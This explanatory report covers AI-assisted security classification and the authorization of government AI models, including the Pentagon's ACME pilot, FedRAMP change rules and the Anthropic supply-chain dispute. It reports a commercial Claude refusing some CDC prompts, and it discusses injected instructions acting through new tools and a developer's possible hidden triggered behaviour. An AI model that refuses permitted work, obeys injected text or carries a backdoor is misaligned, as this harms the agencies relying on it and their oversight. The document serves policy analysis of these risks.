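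The best of the six models was 89% accurate on the cleaned cables, and all six missed about 13% of the sensitive ones. The results on cleaned cables are the relevant ones here because an assistant's new answer has no leftover marks. These models are much smaller than today's chatbots, which might do better.

A stronger model would still learn from officials' past decisions, which are inconsistent. Souza and colleagues call for research on how often officials agree about what is classified. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (2026), Lauren Harper describes overclassification as rampant. A classifier trained on such records would also overclassify, and would be scored as accurate when it did.

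The right level also depends on facts outside the text. A port visit may be Secret until the ship arrives and public afterwards, even though the sentence describing it hasn't changed. Gelbard and Hamilton suggest letting the model look up official classification guides, which would have to be current. That seems the most promising use of a model here, because derivative classifiers already match texts to guide entries, and a person can check the entry.

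### The ACME pilot

The Pentagon plans to try automation on live work. On 5 October 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a pilot of the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI-aided tools that the Air Force developed. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026), a small deployment is to start within six months, by early April 2027. On 24 November, Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026) described ACME as a way to cope with a growing volume of classified material.

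In his memo, Feinberg blames current procedures for incorrect classifications that slow innovation and keep data stuck in separate systems. An August notice to industry said that hundreds of officials with original classification authority were using outdated tools, that error rates were high and that over-classification was frequent. It also reported a backlog of about 140 million pages of paper records. The Department of War has separately sought software built on language models to help write and manage classification guides, at levels up to Top Secret.

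If the pilot succeeds, ACME is to become "the single, digital authoritative reference" for all the department's original classification decisions. This could mean a searchable record of what officials have decided, which would be useful and fairly uncontroversial, and would help with outdated guides. It could also mean a system that makes the decisions, which would conflict with the order, since the order gives original authority only to officials. The department didn't immediately tell DefenseScoop which models the pilot would use.

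Josh Wallin, a fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, agreed that over-classification is a problem and that automation could reduce it. He thought most information isn't sensitive enough for a wrong mark to matter much. But he warned that software could also make mistakes faster, and that wrongly marked information might reach allies with weaker security before anyone noticed. Faster declassification would also give adversaries more pieces of information to combine. He also questioned the pilot's short length.

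Wallin's point about aggregation is the hardest to answer, because ACME could mark every document correctly and still release documents that are damaging in combination. A useful pilot would therefore test groups of documents as well as single ones. It would also report missed secrets separately from unnecessary marks, since overall accuracy could be high simply because most documents are easy to mark.

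### Who answers for a wrong mark?

A person who marks a document badly can face sanctions under the US order. The US Air Force version of the Pentagon's information security manual applies to civilian employees, service members and certain contractors, groups that do not include software.

One answer is to keep a person in charge of every classification marking. The Mack Institute at the Wharton School argues in *Generative AI Adoption in the US Military* that a human in the loop will always be necessary. Its example is a satellite image of a field, which may become highly classified once somebody adds the date, the location and the satellite's orbit. The US Public Interest Declassification Board proposed a version of this arrangement in *Transforming the Security Classification System* (2012). A tool would suggest a level, and if the official using it disagreed, security staff and original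 classifiers would resolve the disagreement and feed the result back into the tool.

The weakness of that design is that only disagreement triggers a review, so an official who accepts every suggestion will never prompt one. The suggestions most likely to do harm are those that are too low but look reasonable. Checking every answer isn't realistic either. At two minutes each, 1,000 answers would take 33 hours, or more than a full day's work for four people.

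A Canisius University blog also describes a shortage of human checkers and considers having a Top Secret model check a Secret model's answers. Its writer expects this to be technically difficult. It would also create a path for information to flow from the higher system to the lower one, because each verdict would reveal something about what the Top Secret system contains.

The ministry can reduce the work by asking for a human decision only when text leaves its original setting. An answer to a North analyst can stay at the highest level of its input while she works with it. If she wants to send part of it to a supplier or another group, she proposes a lower mark, and the software shows her the sources and the relevant guide entry. The record includes her name, the suggested mark and any change she made.

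It is fair to hold her responsible for a mark she could check in this way. The personnel clerk, however, asked about leave forms and had no way to know that the reply was sensitive, so blaming her for the sentence about the engineer company would be unfair. Responsibility for that answer belongs with the officials who decided which documents her assistant could search together and which combinations it should withhold.

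## Does an authorization still hold when the model or its supplier changes?

Suppose an official authorizes the ministry's personnel assistant in January. By June, the supplier has replaced the model's weights twice, reworded its standing instructions and added a tool that reads calendars. The login page looks the same, but the official based the decision on tests of a different system. Classification regimes assume that an authorized system stays the same, or at least that somebody will notice when it changes.

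### What counts as a significant change

US rules treat a change as significant if it is likely to have a substantive effect on a system's security or privacy, according to the federal definition in FedRAMP's *Significant Changes*. Cloud providers used to need the government's permission for such changes. In February 2026, FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* announced that they could notify agencies instead. The old requirement was one of the largest incentives for providers to build separate government versions of their products. The new rules, which become compulsory for certified providers in 2027, are set out in FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026), which includes examples about AI.

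| Type of change | Example | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | Ordinary patches and performance tuning | Nothing |
| Adaptive | Adding a model to an approved AI service, if no new service receives federal data | Notify agencies within 10 business days after finishing |
| Transformative | Training on federal data, or sending it to a new outside service | Notify agencies 30 and again 10 business days before starting, and again afterwards |
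| Change of class | Moving the whole service from Class C to Class D | Undergo a new assessment |

An agency can therefore be using a new model for two weeks before it receives formal notice. The provider decides which type of change it is making. An early draft, FedRAMP's *RFC-0009 Significant Change Notification Technical Assistance*, made the provider solely responsible for that decision and did not require it to consult an assessor about adaptive changes. Under the final rules, providers must keep records of their reasoning, and FedRAMP can request those records. FedRAMP can require advance approval only under a corrective action plan or similar agreement.

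This is reasonable if the main concern is server security. New weights on the same machines don't change who can log in or where the logs go. They may change how the model behaves, but FedRAMP hardly examines that.

Under the US Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025), the system that runs a model needs authorization, but the model itself does not. Adding a model to the system typically doesn't require a new authorization. Before a new model goes into use, staff assess it and add its source, training background, scan results and security tests to the system's file. The guide advises a new authorization if the risk has changed, but the authorizing official makes the final decision.

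Canada and the UK leave more to individual departments. A Canadian department has to keep its own authorization current, and in the UK a department's security advisers decide what to review. Neither country seems to have a public rule that classes a new model as a major or minor change, so two departments could treat the same update differently.

### New weights, new instructions and new tools

New weights can change any answer the model gives, so earlier tests are weak evidence of how it will now behave. Checks that run outside the model are unaffected. If software selects only North's reports before passing anything to the model, a new model can't retrieve East's. A ministry that enforces access this way has far less to retest than one that relies on the model to withhold secrets.

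A change to the standing instructions is easier to overlook. Suppose an engineer adds "include relevant background" to the personnel assistant's instructions because clerks have complained about short answers. The assistant may then mention a colleague's illness when a clerk asks about leave. A provider could plausibly class this edit as routine tuning and not notify anyone. If the ministry writes the instructions itself, FedRAMP's rules for providers don't apply to the edit.

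New tools are usually the most important change, because they let the assistant act on an injected instruction. FedRAMP's examples cover a tool that passes federal data to a new outside company, but they are less clear about a calendar tool from the existing provider, which might count as an adaptive change.

The ministry can set its own rule that the authorizing official must make a new decision before anyone adds a tool that can send, delete or fetch anything. When weights or instructions change, it can require a standard set of tests and involve the official only if the results get worse. It would also need a contract that lets it stay on the old version until the tests are finished.

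### Releases and reviews

OpenAI's service for civilian agencies got a new model while ChatGPT was still being added to GenAI.mil. If a developer released a model every four months and each took six months to reach a network, that network would always be one or two versions behind.

Nobody seems to know how long reviews usually take. In *Outpaced*, Carroll (2026) looked for baseline figures on US authorizations in public and internal government sources and found none for the whole process or any stage of it. She criticizes authorizations for assessing a system at a single point in time. Each one also applies to only one mission, so a team that wants the same software for different work needs its own authorization.

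A slow review can also be dangerous because, while it keeps an untested new model out, it can leave a faulty old one in service. Carroll quotes a former intelligence officer who believed that a group of civilians had died because of software, while critical fixes awaited authorization.

Carroll recommends that once a system meets the critical security controls, officials stop working through the rest as a checklist and have AI attack the system continuously. She acknowledges that this would collect many weaknesses in one place and that people might trust the results too much. The proposal has a further advantage for language models because software can repeat the same tests on every new version.

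The number of tests matters. If a model fails on 1% of questions, the chance that it passes 300 independent tests without a failure is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%.

So 300 clean results give the ministry fairly good grounds to believe the failure rate is below 1%. At 1,000 questions a day, that could still mean up to 10 failures daily. About 3,000 clean results would support a rate below 0.1%, or up to one failure a day. Software can run 3,000 questions overnight. But the result covers only questions like those in the test, and an attacker will look for different ones.

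On an isolated network, the old assumption still holds for the weights, which stay fixed until somebody carries in a new copy.

### What the supplier does after delivery

Some suppliers continue to run part of the system after an official has authorized it. In OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the company describes its February deal to put models on classified networks:

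- The models run only in the cloud, not on devices such as drones.
- OpenAI runs its own safety filters, has full discretion over them, and updates the classifiers, which are programs that detect forbidden uses.
- Cleared OpenAI engineers work alongside government staff, and cleared safety researchers stay "in the loop".
- The department may use the models for all lawful purposes, within limits on surveillance, autonomous weapons and other high-stakes decisions.

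OpenAI argues that this arrangement lets it check for itself that the department respects its limits, whereas some other companies rely mainly on usage policies. OpenAI can end the contract if the government breaks the terms. On 2 March it added language against deliberate domestic surveillance and said that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement.

For an authorizing official, each filter update is a change to the system. A stricter filter might block an analyst's legitimate question about explosives, and a looser one might let through material the official expected the filter to block. In its account, OpenAI doesn't say whether the department tests updates before they take effect.

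Monitoring for misuse also raises a need-to-know problem. Suppose a filter flags a question from an analyst in North, and a cleared OpenAI researcher reviews it. The researcher is cleared for the question's classification level, but the question may reveal what North is working on. The ministry would have to admit the researcher to North's compartment or have its own staff review the question.

Contract documents support part of OpenAI's account. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, that the outlet obtained through a lawsuit. An amendment dated 27 February provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that direct operations. The government redacted the amendment's entire "System Oversight" section, so outsiders can't check how much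 OpenAI can monitor.

The released documents on Google and xAI contain no such section. The government had not yet released those companies' agreements for classified networks, so the absence doesn't show that they have less oversight.

The original 2025 contracts also allowed the military to give OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI test datasets for military uses and briefings on missions and threats to inform their development work. If a developer uses such material to shape its next model, that model's weights may have to carry the same label as the material.

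OpenAI and the Pentagon say the contract document with a request for "minimal refusal rates" was only a draft, and OpenAI says it rejected that wording. But The Intercept had requested only final documents, and nothing it received was marked as a draft. A separate page signed by both sides on 6 February indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to a contract version with the same number. The government's lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, withdrew that confirmation hours later, and eventually said it was not the final version. The lawyer promised to provide the correct one but gave no date. Until the government releases that version, the document is good evidence of what the Pentagon wanted but not of what OpenAI accepted.

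Anthropic had much less technical control over Claude Gov, its models for national security customers. This table compares OpenAI's description with the undisputed facts in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

| | OpenAI's classified deployment | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Safety filters | OpenAI runs and updates them | A monitor scores prompts for risk but can't intervene |
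| Supplier's view of use | Cleared staff take part | No direct view, and no access to the risk scores |
| Limits on use | Contract and technical controls | Contract, with no technical means of enforcement |

### The Anthropic designation

At the start of 2026, Anthropic held a Top Secret facility clearance, granted after 18 months of vetting, and Claude had been authorized at FedRAMP High, IL4 and IL5 since June 2025. The Defense Department then asked Anthropic to permit all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

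On 3 March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems posed a significant supply-chain risk. Three days later, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). No new discovery about the model's weights prompted either decision. The department had identified no supply-chain risk from Anthropic before 2 March, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

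The government first argued that Anthropic had a way into its models after deployment and could interfere with them. It later backed away from this claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model, one whose workings nobody can inspect. Its remaining argument was that Anthropic's public criticism and growing hostility meant the government could not trust the company to protect the integrity of its models.

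Anthropic replied that it can't see how the department uses Claude Gov or enforce its policy by changing the model's behaviour remotely. It also said that its limits reflected what Claude could do reliably, and it repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. It argues that a customer that dislikes those terms can buy elsewhere, and that a disagreement over terms is not evidence of sabotage.

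A developer with no access to a model after delivery can still pose a risk. It could in principle have trained in a behaviour that appears only under certain conditions, and nobody can rule that out by reading the weights. It can also decline to supply a needed update. But these risks apply to every outside developer, and OpenAI, by its own account, has more technical control over its deployed system than Anthropic had. The government's case therefore depends on Anthropic's intentions, which can't be measured by a security assessment of a model.

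A developer can also affect official work without meaning harm. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used a commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix the problem, and the court found no sign that the agency suspected malice. Anyone authorizing a model should test for unwanted refusals, whatever they think of the supplier.

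Two courts heard the dispute because the department had used two laws, as Anthropic (2026) explains in its appeal brief. On 27 August, the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it a fair process and misapplied one of the laws. The department remained free to choose another supplier.

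On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the government under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Bot Mutiny reports that the majority found "ample support" for the view that keeping Claude in the department's systems was a national security risk. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reads the ruling as accepting that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that two judges suggested at the hearing in May that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the vendor could justify the label.

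On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive, and that he skipped the legally required notice and chance to respond. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

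The department didn't wait for the courts. On 10 September, Emil Michael, its technology chief, estimated that about 90% of classified work had moved to other models and expected the rest to follow by the end of the month, Vincent reported. Work on Palantir's Maven, an intelligence and targeting system, had moved months earlier. The 180 days had run out on 2 September, so the department apparently missed its deadline, unless it had granted exceptions. There seems to be no public confirmation that the move is complete.

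Michael said it had been a mistake to rely on a single model, whoever made it. Having several suppliers would make the next withdrawal easier to handle, but it would also require more testing. If an application can run on three models and each changes three times a year, staff have nine versions to assess a year. Michael said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster than both. These impressions are useful, but they don't show whether anyone repeated the security tests on each replacement.

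Software written with a model may remain in a system after the model is removed. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the government told the court in the California case that the designation at issue there would not stop a contractor from using Claude under a general licence to write software for a national security system. The department could still forbid this separately.

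### Security controls written for AI

Governments have started to write controls specifically for AI. The most important for FedRAMP and US defence systems could be a set of overlays from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which maintains the federal catalogue of security controls. An overlay adapts that catalogue to one kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* proposes five overlays, covering language-model assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents and AI developers. NIST renamed the document in October after the administration told agencies to stop using the term "artificial intelligence".

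NIST had hoped to issue the first public draft in late 2025. In January 2026 it published only an outline, *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), which covered predictive AI, the kind that makes forecasts or sorts data instead of writing text. The language-model overlay was still listed as a proposal in October. NIST says organizations may use "as many – or as few" of the suggestions as they like, so the overlays are binding only if another rule or a contract requires them.

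The Defense Department's 2025 guide is more thorough. It lists attacks that reconstruct training data or infer whether a record was in it, both closely related to memorization. It mentions "injection attacks" only in general terms, so a reader could think it means the older database attack. It covers model change best, including assessments for new models, security scans whenever staff add one, and a warning about models that continue training after deployment. It also tells staff to dispose of the weights along with the data when a system is shut down.

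The guide describes itself as best practice and advice on tailoring, and defence organizations may adjust it, but the duty to authorize every system is compulsory. The guide also warns that there is not yet a single set of criteria for deciding when the evidence about a model is sufficient, so two officials could reasonably disagree about the same model.

The UK government published a voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI in January 2025. It lists indirect prompt injection among the risks that set AI apart from other software. Under the code, developers should check that outputs don't let users reconstruct private training data, log changes to system prompts, and test a major update as if it were a new model. ETSI, a European standards organization, based EN 304 223 on the code. That standard is also voluntary, but a buyer can require it in a contract.

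In 2024, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security and American, British, Australian and New Zealand agencies issued non-binding advice on deploying AI securely. It recommends running a full evaluation before switching to a new version of a model. It also recommends checking inputs for prompt injection and limiting output to what a task needs, to make training data harder to reconstruct.

| Controls | Binding? | Memorization | Prompt injection | Model change |
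|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP's change rules | Yes, for certified providers from 2027 | Notice before training on federal data | Not addressed | Notice, usually after the change |
| NIST overlays | No | Language-model overlay unfinished | Language-model overlay unfinished | Language-model overlay unfinished |
| Defense Department guide | No, though authorization is | Attacks that reveal training data | Only as general "injection attacks" | Assessment before use |
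| UK code and ETSI standard | No | Checks on outputs | Named as a risk | New tests for major updates |
| Joint advice with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security | No | Limits on outputs | Checks on inputs | Full evaluation before switching |

Only FedRAMP's rules are binding on their own, and they require the least evidence about a new model's behaviour. The ministry can make up for this by requiring in its contract the tests for major updates and the log of prompt changes set out in the UK code. None of these documents covers what to do when a supplier passes every test and then gets into a dispute with the government. To prepare for that, the ministry needs a second model that it has already tested and an application that can switch to it.
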